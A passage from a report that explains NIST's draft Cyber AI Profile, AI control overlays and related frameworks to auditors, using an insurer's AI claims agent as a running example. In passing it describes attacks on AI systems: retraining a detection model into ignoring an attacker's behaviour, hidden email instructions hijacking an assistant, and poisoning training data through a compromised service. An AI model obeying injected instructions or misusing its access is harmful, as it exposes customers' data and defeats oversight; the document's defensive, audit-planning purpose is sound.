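*Defend* covers the use of AI in security work, such as sorting thousands of alerts to find the few that matter. Megas and colleagues include the risks as well as the benefits. In one of their examples, a detection model keeps learning from daily activity on a network. An attacker repeatedly sets off its alarm without doing any damage. Over time the model starts to classify this behaviour as harmless and stops reporting it, so the attacker can use the same behaviour in a real attack.

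*Thwart* covers resilience against attackers who use AI.

The three areas depend on each other. If the insurer buys an AI tool to sort its alerts, that tool needs protection under Secure, because an attacker who corrupts it could hide the rest of the attack. Thwart depends on the ordinary safeguards that Secure strengthens and on the faster detection that Defend may offer when human analysts cannot keep up. The insurer should then use what it learns about attackers' methods under Thwart to decide how to protect its own systems. Barbara Cuthill, one of the draft's authors, said in NIST's announcement that every organisation will ultimately have to deal with all three areas.

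Secure corresponds closely to attacks on AI systems, and Thwart to attacks made with AI. Harm that an organisation's own agents cause without an attacker has no focus area of its own, although Secure covers parts of it. For example, the considerations for GV.RR-02, on roles and responsibilities, include deciding who is accountable for the actions of autonomous systems. An auditor who plans a check around the three focus areas should add this type of threat to the scope separately.

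### How to read a row

The draft has a table for each Function, with a row for each Subcategory. Each row starts with the outcome as it appears in the CSF. The next column gives general considerations, which apply to more than one focus area, and lists related controls from NIST's general catalogue. Each focus area then has its own column, with a proposed priority, considerations, and references to outside guidance. The Defend column may also list opportunities, which are ways AI could help achieve the outcome.

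The priorities have three levels:

- 1 (High) marks the outcomes most critical to the focus area, which an organisation should typically address first.
- 2 (Moderate) marks the outcomes to address next.
- 3 (Foundational) marks outcomes that are generally important but may be less urgent. Megas and colleagues stress that this does not mean low priority.

The numbers do not measure how difficult an outcome is, and organisations may raise or lower them to suit their own circumstances. Megas and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are subjective and come from observations in the field and expert judgement.

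The table below condenses eight rows. The last column combines points from different parts of each row.

| Outcome | Secure | Defend | Thwart | What the draft adds for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier risks, over the whole relationship (GV.SC-07) | 1 | 1 | 3 | Continuous monitoring of the models, datasets and interfaces that suppliers provide |
| Inventory of software, services and systems (ID.AM-02) | 2 | 2 | 3 | Entries for models, agents and keys, with their integrations and permissions |
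| Inventory of data (ID.AM-07) | 1 | 1 | 3 | Records of where training data came from and how developers transformed it |
| Identities and credentials (PR.AA-01) | 1 | 2 | 1 | A unique, traceable identity for each AI system |
| Access permissions (PR.AA-05) | 1 | 2 | 1 | Separate permissions for agents, limited to what their role requires |
| Monitoring of outside providers (DE.CM-06) | 1 | 2 | 2 | Logs of requests to AI services and of their responses |
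| Monitoring of software and runtime environments (DE.CM-09) | 1 | 1 | 2 | Monitoring of what AI systems receive, produce and do |
| Incident response plans (ID.IM-04) | 3 | 3 | 2 | Steps to cut a model's access, examine its logs and restore an earlier version |

DE.CM-09 shows how the focus areas lead to different questions about one outcome. Under Secure, the organisation needs new monitoring to track an AI system's actions, because the system can create data and run its own code without anyone asking it to. At the insurer, an auditor might pick a claim that the agent handled last month and ask for a record of what the agent read and did. Under Defend, staff should watch the insurer's AI security tools for unexpected file changes or calls to other systems. Under Thwart, the concern is attackers running their AI on the victim's computers, which might show up as unexplained use of computing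 power.

An auditor should expect the same records whether or not a person initiated the AI activity. In this row, Megas and colleagues consider standard practices enough for activities that a person initiates. That is doubtful, because when an employee asks an assistant to summarise the morning's email, a hidden instruction in one of the emails can still take over the activity.

DE.CM-06, which covers outside providers, has a high priority under Secure because many organisations buy their AI as a service, so monitoring the provider matters more than it used to. Megas and colleagues think the methods are the same as for any other provider. An auditor can therefore reuse an existing test, as long as the sample includes the AI provider.

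The rows on identity are easy to turn into tests. If the claims agent logs in with an employee's account, or shares an account with other software, nobody can reliably tell from the log who opened a file. Under PR.AA-01, the insurer would give the agent its own account. PR.AA-05 limits what that account can do, and its entry under Defend adds that staff should review agents' privileges periodically, as they do for administrators.

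Under PR.DS-10, which covers protecting data in use, a model is generally as sensitive as its training data and the data it can reach in use. Megas and colleagues compare a conventional database query, which returns exactly the fields the programmer specified, with an AI search that retrieves material by meaning and is harder to confine. The auditor can compare the list of people allowed to question the claims agent with the list of people allowed to open the files behind it. If the first list is longer, some employees may be able to get information through the agent that they cannot open directly.

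Readers need to check every column of a row, because useful advice is sometimes in an unexpected one. For the software inventory (ID.AM-02), the Secure column says that standard practices apply and that embedded AI can be hard to find, especially in purchased systems. The list of what to record, including agents and their permissions, is under Defend. Similarly, the advice in PR.AA-03 to take the same precautions with each agent as with a privileged user appears only under Defend. An insurer that uses no AI in its security work might well skip the Defend column, but both points apply to its claims agent.

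### Where the high priorities fall

The next table shows the number of ratings of 1 in Govern, Identify, Protect and the monitoring part of Detect. These rows cover most of the work an organisation can do before an incident.

| Part of the framework | Rows | Rated 1 under Secure | Rated 1 under Defend | Rated 1 under Thwart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 31 | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| Identify | 21 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
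| Protect | 22 | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| Detect: continuous monitoring (DE.CM) | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 79 | 21 | 22 | 19 |

Each focus area has a manageable number of top priorities (marked 1), about a quarter of the 79 rows. These often fall on different rows, so an organisation that wanted to address the top priorities in all three areas would be working on 38 rows, nearly half the list.

Under Thwart, the top priorities are concentrated in Protect. This makes sense because an attacker's use of AI makes patching software and protecting credentials much more urgent, but changes little about how a board should oversee security.

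Only five rows have a 1 in all three columns. Three belong to risk assessment: finding vulnerabilities (ID.RA-01), identifying threats (ID.RA-03), and estimating their likelihood and impact (ID.RA-04). The other two are general staff training (PR.AT-01) and log records (PR.PS-04). An auditor with only a few days could reasonably begin with these five. Logs are particularly valuable because many other tests depend on them.

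Some of the lower ratings are hard to defend. Declaring an incident (DE.AE-08) is rated 3 under Secure and Defend and 2 under Thwart, yet RS.MA-02 in the Respond table calls for new criteria for triaging AI incidents. If the triage criteria need to change, the criteria for declaring an incident very likely do too. If the insurer's criteria cover only malware and unauthorised access, they would miss an incident in which an AI claims agent emails the wrong customer's files from its own account and within its permissions. Staff might then never start the response plan.

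The response plan (ID.IM-04) is also rated 3 under Secure, although its row lists steps that an ordinary plan would not contain, such as restoring an earlier version of a model or its dataset. Learning from security tests (ID.IM-02) has the same rating, and the Secure column covers only standard practices, although the row's general considerations recommend attack tests of AI systems and joint testing with the suppliers of models and data.

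Events have made at least one other rating out of date. GV.SC-07, on supplier risk, is rated 3 under Thwart, but the Cathedral intrusion at Anthropic, which came through suppliers' software, is the kind of attack that this column should cover. GV.SC-01 is rated 2 under Thwart, and its entry there does mention that suppliers with access to internal systems may be targets of AI-enabled attacks.

### Why NIST may drop the priorities

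Many commenters found the ratings unclear. Some wanted different names for the levels or an additional level, and others asked how NIST arrived at the numbers. Commenters also asked what it means when a Subcategory has different priorities in the three focus areas. GV.RR-02, for example, is rated 3 under Secure and 1 under Defend, yet accountability for an AI agent seems no less urgent when the agent handles insurance claims than when it blocks network traffic.

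NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), which it circulated before the working session on 28 April, offers four options:

1. keep the three levels, define them better and apply them more consistently
2. add a fourth level for things that an organisation should do before anything else
3. replace the priorities with an indicator of how far AI changes each outcome, from minimal to substantial
4. have no priorities at all.

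NIST prefers not to set priorities in the profile. It argues that a hospital, a retailer and a power company have different priorities, and that a profile for a technology has to serve all of them. An insurer that already uses a profile for the financial sector might find that its priorities conflict with those in the AI profile, and would have to reconcile them before using either. AI also changes so quickly that priority ratings could soon be out of date. Two of NIST's existing technology profiles, on satellite networks and on positioning and timing services, do not include priorities.

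NIST also notes that security managers may use the Profile to justify budget requests, and that a rating of 3 for an outcome critical to their organisation could count against them. This concern is realistic, because a finance director who sees the lowest of three ratings is unlikely to look up the note explaining that it does not mean low priority.

Still, dropping the ratings would remove something that people had asked for. Near the start of its project overview, NIST reports hearing that heads of security are already busy and could benefit from prioritisation. When it released the draft in December 2025, NIST said that the finished Profile would suggest key actions to prioritise. Without ratings, each organisation would set its own priorities in its Target Profile, and an auditor who thought them too lax would have less to cite against them.

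The third option might serve auditors best. The current ratings do not distinguish between outcomes that are important because AI changes them and outcomes that were always important. Protecting stored data (PR.DS-01), for example, is rated 1 under Secure, although Megas and colleagues think the usual safeguards, encryption and backups, remain the right ones. With an indicator of how much AI changes each outcome, auditors could see where an existing test will probably do and where they need a new one.

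### "Standard cybersecurity practices apply"

This phrase appears in 37 of the 74 Secure entries for Govern, Identify and Protect, and in 52 of the 74 Thwart entries. Megas and colleagues use it when they found no considerations unique to the focus area and regard the existing security programme as sufficient. If an outcome has a priority of 1 or 2, the entry should also explain the rating, but several do not. For example, network monitoring (DE.CM-01) has a priority of 1 under Thwart, but the entry contains only the phrase and a pointer to the Defend column.

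Frequent use of the phrase is not a fault in itself. Project participants felt strongly that NIST should build on existing practice rather than invent a separate discipline for AI. NIST gives the example of encryption, which protects a stored model in the same way as any other stored file. Knowing this saves an auditor work.

Commenters had two main objections. The first was that nobody knows exactly which practices are "standard". A hospital, for instance, might take the phrase to include safety regulations, or think that NIST was adding to them. The second was that the phrase can hide real differences, because ordinary safeguards do not fully address attacks specific to language models. One suggestion was to agree on minimum standards for areas such as monitoring data, agents' privileges, and the tests a restored system must pass. These would be much closer to what an auditor can check.

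NIST prefers to respond by changing the wording to "No AI-specific cybersecurity program considerations were identified." This settles the first objection but does less to address the second, because under the accompanying definition the existing programme's activities would still count as sufficient for AI systems, within the context of acceptable risk. A particular insurer's programme may be insufficient even if NIST has identified nothing new. For example, the insurer may encrypt all its databases but overlook the folder that contains the model.

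NIST also considered defining the phrase as a reminder to organisations to make sure that their usual safeguards cover AI components, their connections to other systems, and the channels through which they act. That wording would be better for assurance because it describes what an auditor has to test. Whichever version NIST chooses, an auditor should check whether the existing control covers the AI system rather than treat the phrase as permission to skip the row.

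### What counts as AI

Megas and colleagues deliberately do not define AI, leaving the term open to its broadest sense so that the Profile remains useful as the technology changes. Their examples include language models and agents, but also search engines, scheduling software, recommendation systems and statistical regression.

A broad scope is useful because a narrow definition might leave out systems such as an older fraud model that uses regression, which can also suffer from poisoned data. But an auditor cannot check whether an inventory of AI systems is complete without knowing what belongs in it. Two departments of the same insurer could each report a complete inventory, even if one counted the spam filter and the other counted only the claims agent.

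The simplest solution is to agree on a definition of AI when setting the scope of the audit. A footnote in the draft quotes a definition from NIST's separate AI Risk Management Framework, which describes AI as a machine-based system that generates outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of objectives. This definition is broad, so the insurer might decide which entries deserve most attention by adding a second test, such as whether the system can act without a person's approval.

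The lack of a shared vocabulary came up repeatedly in NIST's consultations. AI specialists and security specialists use different terms, and few people have trained in both fields. NIST reports that participants in the January workshop thought the Profile was on track to provide a consistent vocabulary. A glossary would help, but the draft has only a placeholder for one.

### Agents, examples and format

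*Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) records the themes of the January meeting, which include problems of governance, the stability of the Profile over time, and a wish for use cases. Some requests conflict. In NIST's earlier summary, participants wanted worked examples and help with implementation, especially for smaller organisations, but they did not want guidelines so specific that new technology would soon make them obsolete. NIST can partly satisfy these requests by leaving detailed safeguards to its separate control overlays for AI, so an organisation that wants to know exactly what to configure will need more than the Profile.

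Participants also discussed AI bills of materials, which list an AI system's components, such as models, datasets and software libraries. The draft already mentions them under supplier roles (GV.SC-02), but gives that row a 3 in every column. Such a list would make it much easier for the insurer to find out whether its agent uses a model reported as compromised.

A more practical complaint is that the tables fill some 70 printed pages and readers cannot sort or filter them. Participants asked for a workbook and a machine-readable version, and NIST devoted its session on 12 May to the question. Until NIST produces one, an auditor who wants every row with a 1 under Secure has to compile the list by hand.

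Participants wanted more about agents in all three focus areas. The draft's advice on them is sensible but scattered. PR.PS-05 recommends that organisations limit, isolate, supervise or block an agent's ability to run code of its own choosing. PR.IR-01 recommends letting an agent reach only the networks it needs. Both are rated only 2 under Secure. After Anthropic's incidents with test machines that were unexpectedly online, a 1 for PR.IR-01 would be easier to justify.

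On 5 May, NIST held a working session on agents and "zero trust", an approach in which systems verify every request instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network. The comment period and all three spring sessions ended before the Hugging Face intrusion and Anthropic's disclosures, so neither the draft nor the consultation could address them.

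## Control catalogues and other frameworks used as the basis

An auditor cannot test a CSF outcome as it stands. PR.AA-05, for example, calls for an organisation to set out access permissions in a policy, enforce and review them, and apply least privilege (each account has only the access its task requires) and separation of duties (no one person controls a whole sensitive process). If an insurer uses an AI claims agent, the outcome does not specify which files the agent may read, how often somebody reviews its permissions, or what evidence would satisfy an auditor. The draft Cyber AI Profile adds advice about AI but contains no tests. Auditors therefore need a more detailed document alongside the CSF, usually a control catalogue, which lists specific safeguards.

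### From an outcome to a test

NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53, groups controls into 20 families, such as access control and incident response. US federal agencies must use it, and anyone else may. NIST (2025) issued the current version, Release 5.2.0, in August 2025, mainly to make software updates and patches more secure and reliable.

NIST (2026) explains in a quick-start guide how to get from an outcome to a control. The reader looks up the outcome in NIST's online CSF Reference Tool, filters the references for SP 800-53, opens the control and reads the procedure for assessing it.

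Open Security Architecture's *NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0*, a third-party listing, gives several controls for PR.AA-05, including account management (AC-02), access enforcement (AC-03), separation of duties (AC-05) and least privilege (AC-06). A control can also support several outcomes. AC-03 appears under four, including the protection of stored data (PR.DS-01) and of networks (PR.IR-01). A good test of access enforcement can therefore provide evidence for several lines of a Profile, and a failure can cast doubt on all of them.

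Under AC-06, an organisation gives users, and processes acting on their behalf, only the access they need for their assigned tasks. Because it covers processes as well as users, the control suits AI agents well.

NIST also sorts controls into three baselines, or starting sets, for systems where a security failure would have a low, moderate or high impact. STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, an online copy of the catalogue, lists AC-06 (least privilege) in the moderate and high baselines but not the low one. An insurer that rated its claims agent as low-impact could ignore least privilege and still have every control in its baseline, so an auditor should check the rating before the controls.

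Many controls also contain blanks for the organisation to fill in. AC-06(02), an enhancement (an addition to a base control), requires people with access to certain security functions to use an ordinary account for their other work, and the organisation decides which functions count. *Access Control*, from the US government's programme for approving cloud services, FedRAMP, sets this value to all security functions. Where no outside body sets a value, the auditor should ask whether the organisation's choice is too lenient, as with a Target Profile.

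In a companion publication, SP 800-53A, NIST (2022) provides procedures for verifying that controls are in place, meet their objectives and achieve the desired results. The procedures use three methods:

- *Examine* means studying documents, settings and records. For AC-06, the auditor might compare the access policy with the permissions that the claims agent's account actually has.
- *Interview* means questioning the people involved. An administrator might explain that the agent still has broad permissions from a pilot project because nobody removed them.
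- *Test* means operating a safeguard under set conditions and comparing the result with what should happen. In a copy of the live system, the auditor could use the agent's account to try to open payroll records or another customer's file.

The agent may be able to open more than one customer's file at a time even if this contradicts both the policy and what the administrator says, and only the test would reveal it.

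Assessors can adjust how rigorous they are. In a related guide for organisations outside government that hold sensitive government information, NIST describes two ways to do this, depth (how closely assessors look) and coverage (how much they look at). An auditor who tries two files with one agent on a single afternoon has some evidence, but not enough to give reasonable assurance about the whole year.

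Even a thorough test of AC-06 covers only what the agent can reach, and not whether it would obey a hidden instruction.

### NIST's control overlays for AI

NIST is planning a series of control overlays so that auditors do not have to work out separately how each control applies to AI. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of controls, enhancements and guidance, derived by adapting a baseline. NIST says organisations do not have to use the overlays.

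The project has five use cases, and NIST plans to cover them in four volumes after an introductory report. NIST (2026) gave the planned order of release in an annotated outline that it published in January for the second Cyber AI Profile workshop:

| Report | Subject |
|---|---|
| IR 8605 | Overview and methodology |
| IR 8605A | Using and fine-tuning predictive AI |
| IR 8605B | Adapting and using generative AI, such as an assistant based on a language model |
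| IR 8605C | Security controls for AI developers |
| IR 8605D | Using AI agents, with one use case for a single agent and another for several working together |

NIST's timetable for its control overlays has slipped. After releasing a concept paper in August 2025, NIST aimed to publish the first public draft early in the fiscal year beginning that October. By January 2026, it aimed to publish drafts of the first two reports by the third fiscal quarter (April to June 2026) and finalise the whole series in 2027 if resources allow. The project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, recorded a change of name on 20 October 2026, but its most recent document was still the January outline. Agents come last in the planned order, although auditors probably need the most help with them.

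The outline shows how NIST intends to build an overlay. Its staff match the attacks in the agency's 2025 taxonomy to controls in SP 800-53. They then identify the controls that an organisation should already have under the moderate baseline, and adapt the selected controls to two use cases: a model that predicts when machinery will need maintenance, and a model that screens job applicants' CVs.

The outline works through eleven controls and names almost 50 more as candidates. Its entry for AC-06 contains the following:

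| Part of the entry | Content for AC-06 |
|---|---|
| In the moderate baseline? | Yes |
| Stage of the AI life cycle | Continuous |
| Assumption | Access control for the AI system may be part of the organisation-wide system |
| Requirement | Unchanged |
| Added guidance | Minimum access rights for users, services, models and pipelines; separate identities for training pipelines, live services and monitoring agents; service accounts limited to specific datasets, model files and computing resources |
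| Related attacks | Two codes from the 2025 taxonomy, for model poisoning and data poisoning |

The added guidance suggests tests that the original control does not. For the insurer's fraud model, an auditor could check whether the training software and the live service have separate accounts, and then whether the live service's account can change the training data. If it can, an intruder who takes over the live service could poison the next version of the model.

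NIST leaves the requirements of all eleven controls unchanged and adds guidance to each. For RA-05, it also suggests a value for a blank in the control, saying that organisations should scan for vulnerabilities at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals that reflect the risk. This makes the overlay easy to adopt, but guidance is a weaker criterion than a requirement. For example, NIST writes that organisations "consider" giving each service a separate identity. A manager who considered this and decided against it could fairly dispute an audit finding, unless the auditor and the organisation had agreed beforehand to use the guidance as a criterion.

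The most important gap for a readiness check is response, because neither the worked examples nor the list of candidate controls includes any from the incident response or contingency planning families. NIST says the list is incomplete and assumes that organisations already have the moderate baseline, which includes controls from both families. But auditors will still have to add their own questions about recovering an AI model.

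Some of the advice is also risky to apply to other kinds of AI. Under SI-03(08), which covers unauthorised commands, NIST recommends checking incoming data for system commands, much as existing tools identify SQL injection. This is reasonable for a model that reads sensor data, but it would give false assurance about prompt injection in a language model. The attack codes may also change, since NIST is consulting on a new edition of the taxonomy.

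### The main alternatives

Organisations outside the US government often use a different basis or combine one with the CSF. The table compares the main options by what they cover, who checks conformity, and what a customer or board receives.

| Basis | What it covers | Who checks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 (2022) and ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Management systems for information security and for AI | Independent certification bodies | Certificates, normally valid for three years, with annual surveillance audits |
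| COBIT 2019 | Governance and management of all IT, in 40 objectives | The organisation or its auditors | Capability ratings from 0 to 5 |
| UK AI Cyber Security Code of Practice (2025) and ETSI EN 304 223 (2026) | Security of AI systems from design to disposal, in 13 principles | The organisation or an assessor it hires | A report or declaration |
| Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix (2025) | AI services, mainly in the cloud, in 243 control objectives | The supplier itself at the first level, an outside certifier at the second | An entry in a public registry |
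| HITRUST's AI security certification (2024) | Up to 44 AI requirements on top of a general security assessment | An approved assessor firm, then HITRUST | A certificate for one or two years |
| Cyber Risk Institute's Profile (version 2.1) | Cybersecurity of financial institutions, in more than 300 statements based on the CSF | The institution and its auditors | A completed assessment arranged like the CSF |
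| Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework (2026) | AI risks in financial institutions, in 230 control objectives | The institution and its auditors | An assessment that reflects how far the institution has adopted AI |

ISO/IEC 27001 is the usual choice for a company whose customers want a certificate. A certified company must run a cycle of risk assessment, treatment, internal audit and management review, but it does not have to adopt a fixed list of safeguards. IIA-Australia's *Mapping of the Cybersecurity Topical Requirement to other Frameworks* (2025) notes in a footnote that the controls in the standard's annex are suggestions, are not exhaustive and call for judgement. The company must explain in a Statement of Applicability which of these controls it has left out. A customer should therefore ask for this statement along with the certificate and check the certificate's scope,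 because a certificate that covers the insurer's data centre may exclude the claims agent.

ISO/IEC 42001 applies the same type of management cycle to AI. It covers responsibilities, data, suppliers and the effects of AI on individuals and society, but gives little guidance on how to withstand specific attacks such as prompt injection. On its own, this certificate is fairly weak evidence of a supplier's security. The two standards work better together, and because they have the same structure, one audit team can assess both in a single visit. Since 2025, ISO/IEC 42006 has set requirements for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems, which should make the certificates more consistent.

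COBIT comes from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security managers. It is strong on who makes decisions and how the organisation monitors them, but weak on the technical details of AI attacks. ISACA certifies individuals but not organisations. COBIT suits an audit department that already uses it to plan IT audits and can take AI tests from another catalogue.

The UK government published its voluntary AI Cyber Security Code of Practice in January 2025. ETSI, a European standards body, turned it into a technical specification that spring and a European Standard in January 2026. Of the options in the table, it deals most directly with securing an AI system. It distinguishes requirements from recommendations and assigns them to particular parties, such as developers and the organisations that operate AI systems. Developers and operators must create, test and maintain an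 incident management plan and a recovery plan for the AI system, which NIST's January outline leaves out. The Code was published without a certification scheme, so the reliability of a claim to follow it depends on how compliance was assessed.

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, and HITRUST, a certification company with roots in health care, mainly help organisations judge suppliers. The Alliance's AI Controls Matrix divides responsibility among the parties to an AI service, such as the developer of the model and the company that builds an application on it. This helps when an insurer and its supplier each assume the other keeps the logs. However, a first-level entry in the Alliance's registry contains only the supplier's own answers. At the second level, the supplier also needs an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. HITRUST certification involves more checking because an outside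 firm tests the controls and HITRUST reviews that work before issuing a certificate.

Financial institutions have the most developed version of the CSF. In its Profile, the Cyber Risk Institute, a coalition of financial firms and trade associations, breaks each outcome into diagnostic statements that an institution can answer. The first one under PR.AA-05, for example, concerns limits on access privileges. US banking regulators named the CSF and the Profile among the alternatives to their own cybersecurity assessment tool before retiring it in August 2025. The Treasury released the separate AI framework in February 2026.

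The OCC, which supervises national banks in the US, has written a framework for examiners who evaluate how banks use AI in areas such as credit decisions, payments and fraud detection (OCC, 2026). It covers cybersecurity, testing, suppliers, operational resilience and internal audit, and includes example controls and risk tiers for AI agents. A bank's auditors should compare their plans with it even if they base them on another framework, since examiners will probably ask about the same subjects.

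### The AI Risk Management Framework

NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 and added a profile for generative AI in 2024, as Cybersecurity Dive reports. The framework covers an AI system's safety, fairness, reliability, explainability and privacy as well as its security. Its functions are Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. It is easy to confuse with the CSF, which also comes from NIST and has a Govern function.

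If the insurer's fraud model wrongly flags claims from one ethnic group more often than others, this is a serious failure under the AI Risk Management Framework. A check based on the CSF could easily miss it, because it may involve no attack or security breach. However, the AI Risk Management Framework gives little guidance on securing an AI system, and refers readers to the CSF and NIST's general risk management process for that. NIST says that organisations can use its AI and security frameworks together, because the security of an AI system depends on the infrastructure it runs on.

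On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of the successor, SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. The announcement's graphic still shows the same four functions. Auditors should keep using version 1.0 as a criterion until NIST finishes the new version. The completed Cyber AI Profile should make the two frameworks easier to combine, since NIST plans to link it to the AI Risk Management Framework.

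### Crosswalks and what a mapping proves

An organisation that has to satisfy several frameworks can avoid testing the same safeguard repeatedly by using a crosswalk, a table that links related items in different documents. One piece of evidence can then serve for several frameworks. NIST's quick-start guide describes an organisation that uses the CSF and wants to adopt ISO/IEC 27001 too. The organisation exports the links between the two, then checks which requirements it already meets, which it does not, and which conflict.

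OWASP, a non-profit organisation best known for its lists of common software weaknesses, published the *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* on 1 September 2026. The crosswalk links 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including the EU AI Act and frameworks from NIST and ISO. The vulnerabilities concern language models, agents and data security.

OWASP suggests using the crosswalk to find gaps in coverage. An auditor at the insurer could mark which of the 51 vulnerabilities apply to the claims agent, then look for any that have no corresponding control in the audit plan. This is a quick way to find omissions, such as a missing test of the agent's long-term memory.

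A vulnerability is not necessarily addressed because a control is mapped to it. The mapping shows only that somebody thought the control was relevant to the attack. The insurer may not have the control, or the control may not work or be enough to stop the attack. For example, if a crosswalk links prompt injection to input validation, the insurer might mark the row as covered because it has a filter for known attack phrases, even though such a filter stops only some injections.

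Mappings for conventional attacks have the same weakness. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-6* links least privilege to a long list of attack techniques and labels each one "Protects". One of these is drive-by compromise, in which a user's computer becomes infected when they visit a website. Least privilege does not stop the user from visiting the site, but it usefully limits what the malicious software can do afterwards. The centre is more careful in its mapping of the Cyber Risk Institute's Profile, where it comments that restricting privileges "can help mitigate" certain techniques. This distinction is lost if a spreadsheet keeps the link but omits the comment.

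The IIA's cybersecurity requirement includes an incident process that covers detection, containment, recovery and later analysis, and that the organisation periodically tests. For the first maturity level of the Essential Eight, an Australian government list of basic safeguards, IIA-Australia's mapping matches this process only to "Regular backups", which help with recovery but do not detect or contain anything. For ISO/IEC 27001, the mapping lists only a general clause on operational planning and control, even though the standard's annex contains several controls for incidents. An auditor who relied on this row of the mapping could miss the best criteria in the standard.

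Quality control is also limited. NIST's catalogue of mappings accepts submissions from outside organisations. NIST does a limited check that these follow its submission rules, but it does not check whether the links are correct, and listing a mapping does not mean NIST endorses it. OWASP provides its material without a warranty of accuracy. Errors can also build up when someone chains mappings. Even if a vulnerability relates to a control, and the control to a CSF outcome, the vulnerability and the outcome may have little to do with each other.

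AI tools now make such chains easy to produce. The March draft of the quick-start guide described AI finding overlaps and gaps that nobody had explicitly mapped. NIST's August announcement of the final version, *Using Informative References for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (2026), added that this use of AI needs continuous evaluation and improvement. An auditor should treat a link that an AI tool has proposed as a suggestion about where to look, and base the finding on a test of the safeguard itself.

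### Which basis suits which organisation

The best starting point is usually the framework the organisation already uses, as long as the auditor extends it to AI. Replacing it would take months and would not make the claims agent any safer in the meantime.

A US federal agency must use SP 800-53. It can treat the January outline as advice for predictive AI while it waits for the overlays. A private company that already has a CSF Profile and doesn't need a certificate can keep the Profile and add a few SP 800-53 controls for its riskiest AI systems. For an AI agent, AC-06 and the controls on logging and monitoring are sensible starting points. Adopting the whole catalogue would be excessive for most companies.

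A company that sells to customers in many countries will probably need ISO/IEC 27001, with its AI systems explicitly in scope. It can add ISO/IEC 42001 when customers also ask how it governs AI. If it trains its own models, the ETSI standard is a better source of technical criteria than either ISO standard. A company that sells AI as a cloud service has good reason to complete the AI Controls Matrix. HITRUST makes most sense for suppliers to US health care, where customers already know its certificates.

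The Cyber Risk Institute's Profile is the natural choice for a US bank because it is close to both the CSF and the questions supervisors ask. It is also the natural choice for the insurer in these examples, although the insurer has different regulators. The insurer could apply the ETSI standard's requirement for tested incident and recovery plans to the agent, and ask the supplier of the underlying model for an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covering the service it buys.

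A small business that only uses AI products made by others does not need a catalogue. It could work through the UK Code's 13 principles in a day or two and spend the rest of its time on basic safeguards such as multi-factor authentication.

The auditor should name the exact framework document and version in the opinion, because a board cannot tell from "NIST" or "ISO" alone which criteria the organisation met.

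## How auditors check readiness, step by step

Since 5 February 2026, internal auditors who follow the profession's global standards have had to meet the IIA's *Cybersecurity Topical Requirement* (2025) when they give assurance on cybersecurity. It sets a common minimum of 17 requirements, each describing something that auditors must assess. It does not bind outside auditors or certification bodies. The text does not mention AI, so auditors have to work out which parts apply to a system such as an insurer's AI claims agent.

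### When the requirement applies

The Topical Requirement applies when cybersecurity is already in the audit plan, when auditors come across it during another audit, or when someone such as the board or a regulator asks for an audit outside the plan. It is mandatory for assurance work and recommended for advisory work.

The second situation will probably cover many AI systems. The IIA's *Cybersecurity Topical Requirement User Guide* (2025) gives the example of auditors who discover a risk in the web form for purchase orders while reviewing accounts payable. Similarly, auditors reviewing how an insurer pays claims might discover that an AI agent reads customers' email. They would then have to decide which of the 17 requirements apply.

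Auditors may exclude a requirement, but they must record the reason and keep the record. Acceptable reasons in the user guide include that the audit department covers the subject in rotation or that the risk is low in that particular audit. According to the IIA's *Cybersecurity Topical Requirement Webinar*, a department that ignores the requirements or gives no reason for an exclusion may receive a poor result in its next quality assessment. Internal Auditor's *Topical Requirements Raise the Standard* adds that assessors look for a risk-based approach and sound reasons, and do not expect auditors to apply every requirement every time.

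The IIA's *Topical Requirements Application Guidance* (2025) makes the requirements mandatory only when a risk exceeds a threshold based on how much risk the organisation is willing to accept. This is sensible for minor risks, but it leaves a gap for new technology. If nobody has assessed the claims agent, it has no risk score, and auditors could leave it out and still have complete paperwork. A reviewer should therefore read the reasons for exclusions, not just confirm that they exist.

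The guidance also allows auditors to spread the requirements over several years. That is slow for AI agents, which may have a new model and new permissions within months. An audit department that does this should probably check an agent's permissions, logs and shutdown procedure in the first year.

Where controls are still immature, the IIA suggests using the requirements as guidance for an advisory engagement. This could suit a company that has just started to use agents, as long as its board understands it is receiving advice and not assurance.

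### The 17 requirements and what they mean for AI

The table below summarises the requirements. The middle column gives the main CSF references from the mapping in the user guide, and the last column shows how each requirement might apply to the claims agent.

| Requirement | Main CSF references | Application to the claims agent |
|---|---|---|
| Governance A: strategy, objectives and board updates | GV.RM, GV.PO, GV.OV | Board reports cover the agent's risks and the cost of securing it |
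| Governance B: policies and procedures | GV.PO, GV.OV, GV.SC | Rules on who may approve and connect AI tools |
| Governance C: roles and skills | GV.RR, GV.SC-02 | A named owner who understands the agent |
| Governance D: discussion with stakeholders | GV.RM, GV.OC-02, GV.SC-03 | Regular contact with claims staff, lawyers and the model's supplier |
| Risk A: assessment and monitoring of threats | GV.RM, GV.OC-01 | Prompt injection appears in the risk register |
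| Risk B: risk management across the organisation | GV.RM, GV.RR, GV.SC-07 | The claims and purchasing departments take part |
| Risk C: accountability and reporting | GV.RR, GV.OV | Somebody reports regularly on the agent's risks |
| Risk D: quick escalation | GV.RM, ID.RA, RS.MA-04 | Serious flaws in the agent reach senior managers fast |
| Risk E: awareness and review of gaps | PR.AT, GV.RR-04, GV.PO | Staff training covers AI tools |
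| Risk F: incident response and recovery, with periodic tests | RS, RC | The plans cover the agent |
| Controls A: internal and supplier controls | PR, DE, RS, RC, GV.SC | The insurer evaluates its own safeguards and the supplier's |
| Controls B: training of security staff | PR.AT, GV.RR-03 | Security staff can interpret the agent's logs |
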